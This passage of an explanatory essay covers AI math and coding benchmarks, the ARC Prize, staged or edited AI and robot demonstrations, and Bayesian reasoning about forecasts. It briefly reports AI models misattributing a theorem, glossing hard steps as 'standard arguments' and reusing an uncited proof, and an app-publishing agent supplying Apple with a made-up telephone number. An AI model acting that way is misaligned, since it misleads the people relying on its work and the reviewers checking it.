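| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, used directly | 7 | $36 |
| October 2026 | Humanize, built on the open-weight Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

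Together, the four June systems earned passes on seven problems. ProofCouncil, which queries several models many times and checks their answers, produced no output on one problem because of errors on OpenAI's side. It might well have scored seven without those errors, since its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved that problem on its own for $11.

The time a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. The $11 problem, about irreducible elements of lattices, had taken two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort. Larry Guth had spent about two weeks of part-time work on a geometry problem that no system solved. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at Guth's problem relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and credited it to an earlier paper of his that does not contain it. Referees noticed similar evasions in answers to other problems,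 which gave pages of detail on routine steps but appealed vaguely to "standard arguments" at the hard step. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof, and two of them did not cite it, though they reused its author's notation, including the same letters. However, ProofCouncil's answer to a probability problem was new, and stronger in one respect than the human proof.

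News reports treated the June result as a defeat for AI, although no people took the test. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* was among the milder headlines. Nature reported that the models had not lived up to top mathematicians, and Husain (2026), in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, concluded that people were still ahead. Mathematicians scored ten out of ten only because the organisers had chosen problems that somebody had already solved, and a specialist in one of the ten fields would probably have failed most of the others. Husain did point out that Google's Aletheia, a system designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Mythos were missing, and that a month earlier an OpenAI model had settled an 80-year-old Erdős problem.

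The October test had new problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, and deducted points for wrong answers. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was answered correctly by at least one system. Ten problems are too few to measure improvement well. A system with a steady 75% success rate would pass six or fewer about 22% of the time and nine or more about 24% of the time, so ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine could be partly luck. Luck is less likely to explain the fall in cost. The systems still credited other people's work poorly, and referees thought only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited the literature adequately.

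The open-weight result is a reason for caution about olympiad scores. Das had given full marks on the 2026 IMO to four models, including Kimi K3, the model behind the system that failed all ten research problems. The list of entrants in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that the October system was only one way of using Kimi K3, and a better one might have solved at least one problem. Still, the research problems easily separated Kimi K3 from the leading American models, even though the IMO no longer could.

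Stronger evidence against the June headlines came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372, or about 234, and settle special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for cutting-edge mathematics.

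One paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros still in question have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. No one had previously ruled out a strip of any fixed width. The mathematician Tim Santens says in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed in November, also with the help of AI. Another October paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

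The model solved at least some of these problems by applying known methods to new problems. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two otherwise unrelated problems.

Despite these results, First Proof's June test was a fair test of what the public could buy that month. The mistake was to take it as a sign of what AI would be unable to do that year. First Proof gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro one attempt at each problem, for about $12. OpenAI's October results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000, and the zeta result needed more. OpenAI also chose what to publish from 4,000 attempts, and only about 6% of the problems it posed ended in a full solution. It disclosed the number of attempts, which companies rarely do, but published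 its prompts for only ten results.

### The ARC Prize

Chess, mathematics and programming all reward study, so a high score may partly reflect how much similar material a model has seen. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, intended to require reasoning about something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and then apply it to another grid. Most people can do this without preparation.

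The ARC Prize, which began in 2024, pays for programs that solve such puzzles cheaply. Entries run on the contest website's computers without internet access, so they can't use a commercial model. In 2025 each run could use about $50 of computing. Winners have to publish their code. The grand prize, $700,000 in 2025, required a score of 85%.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the winning team scored 53.5% in the contest's first year. In December 2024, just after the contest closed, OpenAI announced that a preview of its o3 model had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The winning team and OpenAI used different hidden sets of puzzles, and OpenAI's larger run exceeded all of the prize's cost limits. The announced scores were also a poor guide to the released model. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the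 preview, and it scored about 53% at a medium setting in ARC Prize's own test.

The organisers had meanwhile made a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored only 3%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two Nvidia engineers won that year's contest with 24%, at about 20 cents per puzzle. The best commercial model tested by then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at about $2.20 per puzzle. One of the prizes for papers went to work on a network with only 7 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a commercial model has. It scored 45% on the first set of puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

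The entrants' lead in efficiency did not predict who would first solve the puzzles. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the prize's threshold. The model was ineligible for the contest because OpenAI does not publish it.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The launch rules measured efficiency in moves instead of money. If a human baseline player finished a level in *h* moves and the AI took *a*, the score for that level was

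(*h*/*a*)²,

with a maximum of 1. An AI that took ten times as many moves as the person therefore got 1%, and one that never finished got nothing. People could finish all the games. The leading models scored below 1%.

Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), by AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which verified the perfect score. The setup is the software that passes information between the game and the model. It can determine how the model receives each screen, how much of the earlier play the model can still access, and whether the model can write itself notes.

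The foundation had shown in March how much the setup can matter. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the standard setup and 97.1% with one that university researchers wrote. On another game, it scored 0% with both. A setup that helps on some games may not help on others, so the foundation wanted a common one for comparing models.

The 30-point gap is also smaller than it looks. Under the launch rules, an AI that finished every level but took 19% more moves than the human baseline would score about 70%. The adapted setup may have mainly saved the model some wasted moves, though the overall score alone can't show whether the model also finished more games.

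The choice of setup reverses the order of the companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). OpenAI was almost nine points behind on that setup, but comparing its 100% from a different setup with Anthropic's 79% would put it well ahead. The setup matters much less for following the trend. A rise from below 1% to 70% on the same setup in eight months is very fast progress, and the models with those two scores were both on general sale.

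### From solved problems to released software

A contest problem is fully specified, and solutions are judged quickly. In ordinary programming, someone has to decide what to build, and the software's maintainers have to accept the change and support it afterwards.

For some time the usual test of AI coding was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports on which a model passes if its code change satisfies the project's automatic tests. In March 2026 METR, an independent group that measures AI abilities, published a study in which four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their tendency to reject some human changes. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to comments. Epoch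 AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) recounts that OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark a month before METR's study, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct answers.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, that is, make it part of the software. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. A few months earlier, a model had solved every problem at the AtCoder final. Together, these results show that a model can outscore the world's best competitive programmers while about half of what such models write for a real project falls short of the maintainer's standard. The gap does not measure how much harder it is to satisfy a maintainer than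 a contest judge, because the two tests differ in difficulty as well as in kind.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not simply worse. But developers who know that managers are counting changes can split their work into smaller ones, so the company may not have got twice as much useful software.

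*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) summarises a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang that also counted finished products. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

A simple model shows how this can happen without the code being bad. If writing code is a share *c* of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

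1/(1 − *c* + *c*/*s*).

With *s* at 2.8, an overall gain of 30% means that *c* is about 36%. Programmers would then spend the other 64% of their effort on planning, review, testing and agreeing what to release, none of which AtCoder scores. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56% unless the other work also got faster. The figures might also reflect larger releases, or experiments that programmers never meant to publish.

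Downloads did not keep up with the extra coding either, so users were not adopting new software nearly as fast as AI was helping people write it.

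## How do demonstrations distort what people believe about a system?

Demonstrations mislead people mainly by leaving out failed attempts and human help. Viewers also wrongly expect a machine that did one impressive thing to do anything else a person would find about as hard. The makers of demonstrations set their own problems, whereas in the mathematics and programming contests outsiders at least set them.

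### The Georgetown-IBM experiment

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" almost at once. The New York Times put the story on its front page.

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a very small program, with a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings and six rules. A rule could look only at neighbouring words, choose between two English translations, and swap the order of two items. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle", and a code attached to it made the machine check the next entry. The machine printed "angle" if that entry was the ending *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule translated the ending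 *-a* as "of" and put it first, giving "of angle".

Most of the 60 or so sentences came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as one substance being obtained from another. With more nouns, the program could have translated many more sentences of that kind. The reporters preferred the 20 or so sentences on other subjects, including one about a military court and a sergeant. The team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for those sentences. None of the sentences in the demonstration was a question or contained a negative or a second clause.

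Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, reportedly predicted that machines might translate important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years". He also expected 100 rules to be enough for 20,000 words, or one rule for every 200 words, whereas the demonstration had needed one for about every 42 entries. The experiment had not tested whether a bigger vocabulary would need proportionally fewer rules.

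Government money for a full project arrived in 1956. The researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. The funding agencies later set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported in 1966. Its chairman was John Pierce, the research manager who had complained of deceit and glamour in the field. *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the report on the National Academies' site, found no machine translation of general scientific text and none "in immediate prospect". When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct them, and this took slightly longer and cost more than translating by hand.

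The committee printed some of the 1954 sentences after recent samples from four other systems, and the 1954 sentences were far easier to read. One of the recent systems had translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Hutchins calls the comparison invalid because the 1954 program was a showcase for a few chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate real articles. That is a good defence of the later researchers, but the funders had already made the same comparison when they expected a full system to produce text as readable as the showcase's.

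Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects by the time the report came out. Free, fairly fluent translation of ordinary text reached the public in 2016 and 2017, when Google switched its service to neural networks. These networks had learned from millions of translated sentences and didn't need handwritten rules like Dostert's.

### A mapped road, a call centre and still pictures

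In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. A caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Six years later Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, had to explain the video under oath in a lawsuit over a fatal crash.

Elluswamy's team had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023). Drivers had taken control during test runs, and a car trying to park itself had hit a fence. Customers could not buy the system in the video. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build". Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla’s Autopilot claims cross the line?*, notes that neither Tesla nor Elon Musk mentioned the failures, and that Musk said the drive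 involved "no human input at all". That may have been true of the filmed drive, but not of the earlier attempts.

Google's Duplex, a voice assistant that telephones businesses, is a less clear case. In May 2018 the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of it calling a hair salon and a restaurant. The World Economic Forum's *Google’s AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018) pointed out that the calls were not live and that Google had probably picked them from many tests. For *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018), Axios reporters called more than two dozen salons and restaurants. All of them gave the name of the business when they answered, but neither person in Google's recordings did. Google would not identify the two businesses, even in confidence, or say whether it had edited the calls.

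Google then let journalists answer Duplex calls themselves. One of them confused the system by asking about allergies and high chairs, but did not notice when a human operator took over (Gruber, 2018). A year later the service was widely available, and Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) reports that, according to Google, a person in a call centre began about 25% of the calls and 15% needed a person to step in. The machine handled about 60% of calls alone, or 64% if the second figure covers only the calls it began. Of four successful bookings by the New York Times, people completed three. Duplex could do the job much of the time, but Pichai's recordings did not show how often it needed people.

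In December 2023 Google released a video in which a person seems to chat with its Gemini model while drawing, squeezing a rubber duck and shuffling cups. The model had actually received still pictures and typed text. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google's staff had told the model in writing that the duck squeaked and, for the cup trick, had told it where the ball was and supplied pictures of the swaps. In the video, the model also seems to invent a guessing game with a map, but the typed prompt had explained the game and given examples of right and wrong answers.

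Google explained how it had made the video in a blog post on the day of the release, but the note under the video mentioned only faster responses. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference held by Fortune (2023) that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and answers were. Her defense doesn't address the complaint that the editing made the model appear to follow live speech and video when it had not. The BBC judged that, without this apparent ability, the model's abilities were much like those of GPT-4, a rival already on sale.

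### Who is steering the robot?

Makers of humanoid robots can easily improve a demonstration by having a person steer the robot from out of view. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event, and reporters soon learned that people had operated them remotely for much of the evening.

Some makers are open about using human operators. The Californian company 1X offers a home robot, Neo, for $20,000 with an "Expert Mode", in which workers wearing headsets guide it through chores. DigiconAsia describes a demonstration video in which Neo needed human control even to pick up a water bottle or fold a sweater. A person was still steering Neo at an industry event in 2026, according to Humanoid Guide's *Robotics Summit Report Flags Humanoid Teleoperation Limits*. An engineer piloted Boston Dynamics' Atlas when it first walked before an audience, in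 Las Vegas in January 2026 (Newser's *Boston Dynamics Unveils New Humanoid Robot* (2026)).

A demonstration in which a person steers the robot is still evidence about the robot's hardware. If a person with a headset can make Neo fold a sweater, its hands and motors are good enough for the job, and the missing part is software that can decide what to do. Viewers need to know who made the decisions to tell whether a video shows capable software or only capable hardware, and videos often leave this out. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from the company Figure, stated that the robot was acting by itself, and one had partial labels. Five did not state who was in control, and the last had no captions to check. None disclosed when a person was steering.

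Viewers also have only the maker's word that a demonstration's label is accurate. In May 2026 Figure streamed several days of its robots sorting packages and said that nobody was controlling them remotely. *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (IEEE RAS, 2026) reports that many viewers did not believe this. They had no proof, but the stream could not settle the question, because a good remote operator and a good program look the same on video. At DARPA's 2015 robot contest, the organisers could interrupt the radio link and watch what the robots did without it.

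In November 2026 Musk said that most demonstrations of humanoids were staged, and he described a simple test involving an apple. Müller reports in *Figure AI*, a German news report, that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, responded by showing his own robot doing the test. Letting a rival choose the task removes one of the maker's advantages, but Figure still controlled the setting and the number of attempts.

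### What one good take can show

If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A robot that succeeds one time in five therefore has an 89% chance of producing at least one good take in ten tries. If the maker films a hundred takes, even a robot that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of producing one. Someone who sees the good take without knowing the number of takes, *k*, can conclude little more than that the success rate, *p*, is above zero.

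Editing helps even more when a task has several steps. Suppose a chore has five steps and the robot gets each one right 60% of the time. It will finish the chore in one continuous take only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If the maker films each step up to five times and joins the successful takes, the chance of a flawless video is about 95%. This is why an uncut recording is much stronger evidence of reliability than an edited one, even if both show the same movements.

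Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend that testers publish the success rate over many attempts, or per dollar spent, alongside the best result, and record every time a person steps in. In a single run of their own, an AI agent wrote a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. They disclosed that the agent had once forgotten where it kept some login details and needed help, and that it had given Apple a made-up telephone number.

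A run without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system fails with probability *f* on each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *f* is approximately 3/*n*. A system with any lower failure rate would produce a clean run more than 5% of the time, so the run cannot rule out those rates with the usual 95% confidence.

| Record without a failure | Failure rate it cannot rule out |
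|---|---|
| 24 hours of work | One failure every 8 hours |
| A 132-mile drive | One failure every 44 miles |
| 250 million miles with no deaths | 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles |

The first row applies to Figure's robots. According to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, Adcock had planned an eight-hour run, extended it because nothing had gone wrong, and reported no failures after a day. That record is still consistent with a robot that fails about once a shift. The second row uses the length of the desert course that Stanford's car completed in 2005. Completing it is consistent with a car that needs rescuing every 44 miles on average, a rate that would be unacceptable for a human driver.

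The last row is roughly the death rate on American roads. To show from deaths alone that its cars were no worse than human drivers, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, or about 400 million with one death. No demonstration can come near this, and even Waymo's cars had driven only 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Less serious crashes are far more common, so companies can measure them much sooner.

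The 3/*n* rule also holds only if the maker reports every trial and the trials resemble ordinary use. Tesla's video met neither condition. A hundred drives without a failure from the same house in Menlo Park would have been good evidence about that route, but would have shown little about streets the engineers had not mapped.

### From one answer to the next

People overrate a system even when nobody has hidden anything. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onwards, wrote about the "first-step fallacy", the belief that any early success is a step along a continuous path to human-level intelligence. He took the idea from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

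The fallacy describes the reaction to the 1954 translations well. But a first step sometimes does lead to further progress, as it did with the neural network that won the ImageNet contest, and people can identify the fallacy only once they know that the method can't reach the goal. It helps to check whether a method keeps working as people extend it. Neural networks improved with more data and computing power, whereas the Georgetown group gave up its coding scheme as soon as it tried to build a larger system.

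The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a different explanation in a 2017 essay on mistakes in AI forecasting. We infer general competence from one performance, which usually works with people. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we can safely assume that they know roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether it is edible. A program that labels the photograph correctly may lack all of this knowledge.

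Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such inferences. They asked paid participants how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them change their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 sets that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

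When two questions were chosen at random, most people did not change their minds. When people did, a small language model could predict the changes. Using that model, Vafa and colleagues estimated that people would change their minds 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one. This matters for demonstrations because editors cut wrong answers.

The researchers then compared the predicted beliefs with how eight real models performed. If *b* is the probability a person gives to a correct answer, and *y* is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is not, the score is

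*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

divided by the highest total possible. The number α is the weight on mistakes. With α = 1, which suits someone who would use a model that is right more than half the time, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. With α = 99, for someone who insists on 99% confidence, it had the worst, 0.379, and a much weaker model called Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the most capable models can inspire false confidence when mistakes are costly.

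The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is too small to support much, especially as each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The low scores themselves are a more solid result. When α is that large, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and 0.38 means that people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This was true of all eight models. Llama 2, for example, correctly worked out which positions some footballers ended up in after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical question that a person who can answer the first can nearly always answer too.

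The experiment has limits. The beliefs in the final comparison were predictions from the small model, volunteers saw only one answer at a time, and people may have become better judges since then. However, the systems' abilities remain uneven, or "jagged", as the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The best models had reached gold-medal level on olympiad mathematics but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

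### Share prices, fraud cases and China's AI plan

People often say that demonstrations move share prices. The best-known example is a February 2023 advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard, which contained a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8% in a day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Google also gave a presentation that day that disappointed many investors, so the mistake may not have caused the whole fall.

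The evidence that misleading demonstrations push prices up is weaker. Alphabet's shares rose about 5% the day after the Gemini launch, but the launch included a new model with strong benchmark scores as well as the video. The shares lost only a small part of that gain when the public learned how Google had made the video. If investors had been relying on it, the shares would probably have fallen further. Tesla's shares fell almost 9% the day after its 2024 event with the remotely operated robots, where the main product was a driverless taxi and Tesla gave few details about it.

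Private companies have no daily share price to examine. Figure was last valued at $39 billion, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), and its videos have surely helped make it famous. But professional investors can ask to see the robots and the accounts, and outsiders don't know what persuaded them.

Regulators have acted against some false claims about AI, mostly when a company misstated a checkable fact. In 2024 two American investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for drive-through restaurants. The company had said the system removed the need for people to take orders, but people were helping with most of them. That April, prosecutors charged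 the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming the app's software completed purchases automatically, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

California's motor-vehicle department was already looking into how Tesla advertised its cars to buyers when Carpenter wrote in early 2023, and in December 2025 a judge in that case found that the name "Autopilot" misled customers. It is much harder to punish a company for a video that shows something real but leaves out nine failed takes, particularly if the company explains the editing elsewhere, as Google did.

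Governments also react to public demonstrations. Two professors who advised the Chinese government told the New York Times in 2017 that AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol had been a kind of Sputnik moment for China. In July 2017, less than two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The match against Ke Jie can hardly have caused the national plan, because two months is very little time to write one. The government had already named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten any professional, so the 2016 match did not give officials the idea. It may well have made them more ambitious or quicker to act, and the professors' account is some evidence that it did.

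The 1954 demonstration had a better-documented effect of this sort. Soviet researchers read about it and started a programme modelled on it, with a prototype ready by early 1956. Hutchins reports that Georgetown had received no official support for further work, despite the publicity. Its first grant came in June 1956, with money from the Central Intelligence Agency, and people at the time thought Soviet interest had prompted it. Each government was responding partly to the other, and both responses began with a program that could translate about 60 sentences.

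### When doubt goes too far

Ignoring all demonstrations because of the call-centre and mapped-road examples would also have led to mistakes. Forecasters have underestimated AI as well as overestimated it.

| Demonstration | When the public could use something comparable | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM, 1954 | Google's neural translation, 2016–17 | More than 60 years |
| Tesla's drive, 2016 | Driving on city streets under the owner's supervision, late 2022 | 6 years |
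| Duplex, 2018 | Restaurant bookings by telephone, 2018–19, with people helping | About 1 year |
| Gemini video, 2023 | Spoken conversation about live video, December 2024 | 1 year |

In December 2024 OpenAI let subscribers talk to ChatGPT about whatever their phone's camera was pointing at, something Gemini had only seemed to do in its video a year earlier. Google offered the same a few months later. Anyone who took the exposure of the video as a sign that the ability was far away would have been badly wrong. The four cases are famous, so their lags may not be typical, but they show that the amount of trickery in a demonstration is a poor guide to how long the real ability will take to arrive. The Georgetown program did translate its sentences on the day, and it had by far the longest lag.

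Even ALPAC, which was right about fluent translation, underestimated how useful imperfect translation could be. In tests it cited, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics were 21% slower and 10% less accurate than readers of human translations. The committee treated this as failure, but the raw translations might have been useful to a scientist who knew no Russian and would otherwise wait weeks for a translator. In 1970, four years after the report, the US Air Force began using a program called Systran to translate Russian technical documents. Its creator, Peter Toma, had worked on the Georgetown project.

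Dreyfus made a similar mistake about chess. In 1965 he mocked the programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. Two years later he lost to a new program, Mac Hack.

Kapoor and colleagues make the best case for paying attention to single successes. What a system can do only with luck, money and occasional help may soon become cheap and common, and people who wait for proof of reliability will have less time to prepare. The agent that published an iPhone app was unreliable, but of the roughly $1,000 it spent, only about $25 went on writing the app. The rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review, a waste that a programmer could easily remove. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before announcing it, so that the company could prepare for a flood of automated submissions.

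## How much should a forecast move after a public success or failure?

A good company video should raise a forecast only a little, but passing a test that outsiders set and score can more than double it. The size of the change should depend on how likely the same video or test result would have been if the technology were not coming.

### Three worked examples

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that robots will be doing laundry for ordinary customers within three years. A company then releases a video of its robot folding shirts. The forecaster has to guess how probable such a video was if the robots will arrive in time, and how probable it was if they won't. Dividing one guess by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule turns that into a new forecast:

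odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(event if true)/P(event if false).

A probability *p* is the same as odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 30% means odds of 3 to 7.

A company with a nearly finished product will almost always have a good video, so the forecaster might put that probability at 0.9. But a company whose product is far from finished can often produce a good video too, say with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 4.5 to 7, and the forecast rises from 30% to 39%.

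Now suppose that a consumer group takes its own laundry to homes the company has never seen, and promises to publish the result either way. If the robots are on their way, the chance of a pass might be 0.7, which is lower than the chance of a good video. If they aren't, it might be only 0.1. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 7, from 3:7 to 3:1, and raises the forecast from 30% to 75%.

The same calculation applies to a failure. Another forecaster starts at 50%, then watches the robots lose a folding contest to hotel staff. New technology often loses its early contests, so the chance of a loss might be 0.6 if the robots are on their way and 0.95 if they are not. The ratio is 0.63, so the forecast falls to 39%.

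| Event | Forecast before | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after | Forecast after the opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company releases a good video | 30% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| Robot passes a blind independent test | 30% | 7 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Robot loses a contest | 50% | 0.63 | 39% | 89% |

The last column follows from the same guesses. If the video had a 90% chance of appearing in one case and 60% in the other, it had a 10% and a 40% chance of not appearing, a ratio of one quarter. An expected video can't raise a forecast much, but the forecast should fall a lot if the video never appears. The forecaster also can't expect the forecast to rise on average. It had a 69% chance of rising to 39% and a 31% chance of falling to 10%, which averages to 30%, the original forecast. So someone who is sure that next month's demonstration will raise their forecast should raise it now.

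Real failures have often deserved even less weight than the lost contest in the example. No car finished DARPA's desert race in 2004, but five finished the next one. Scientific American gave AI a "C–" for First Proof's research problems in June 2026, but by October at least one system had solved each problem in a new set.

### What makes the ratio large or small

The probability of the event if the claim is false usually matters most, and it is the hardest to guess. If the forecaster thinks a robot with no real prospects has a 30% chance of passing the blind test instead of 10%, perhaps because somebody might leak the test to the company, the ratio falls from 7 to 2.3. A pass then raises the forecast to 50% instead of 75%.

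Hidden attempts weaken the evidence in the same way. If a good robot succeeds in 90% of attempts and a poor one in 20%, one success in a single announced attempt favours the good robot by 4.5 to 1. If the company can film ten attempts and publish the best, the good robot is virtually certain to produce a success and the poor one has an 89% chance, so a published success favours the good robot by only 1.1 to 1.

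The ratio also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A success on a single attempt is 25 times as likely for a system that works half the time as for one that works 2% of the time, but only 1.9 times as likely for a system that works 95% of the time as for one that works half the time. One success is therefore strong evidence that a task is feasible but weak evidence that the system is reliable.

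### Who expected olympiad gold?

Contests are good subjects for forecasts because they have dates and published results. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were specialists in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

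The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks of competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts. The superforecasters had given the four actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists had given them 24.6%.

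The forecasters were too optimistic about at least one other technology. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules across the 38 questions, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen. The result therefore doesn't show that extrapolation would have predicted the olympiad gold. In 2022 there were hardly any AI olympiad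 scores to extrapolate from.

One-year forecasts for tests with existing scores have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. It is much easier to forecast a score one year ahead from a recent result than to guess three years ahead whether a machine will cross a threshold.

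### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

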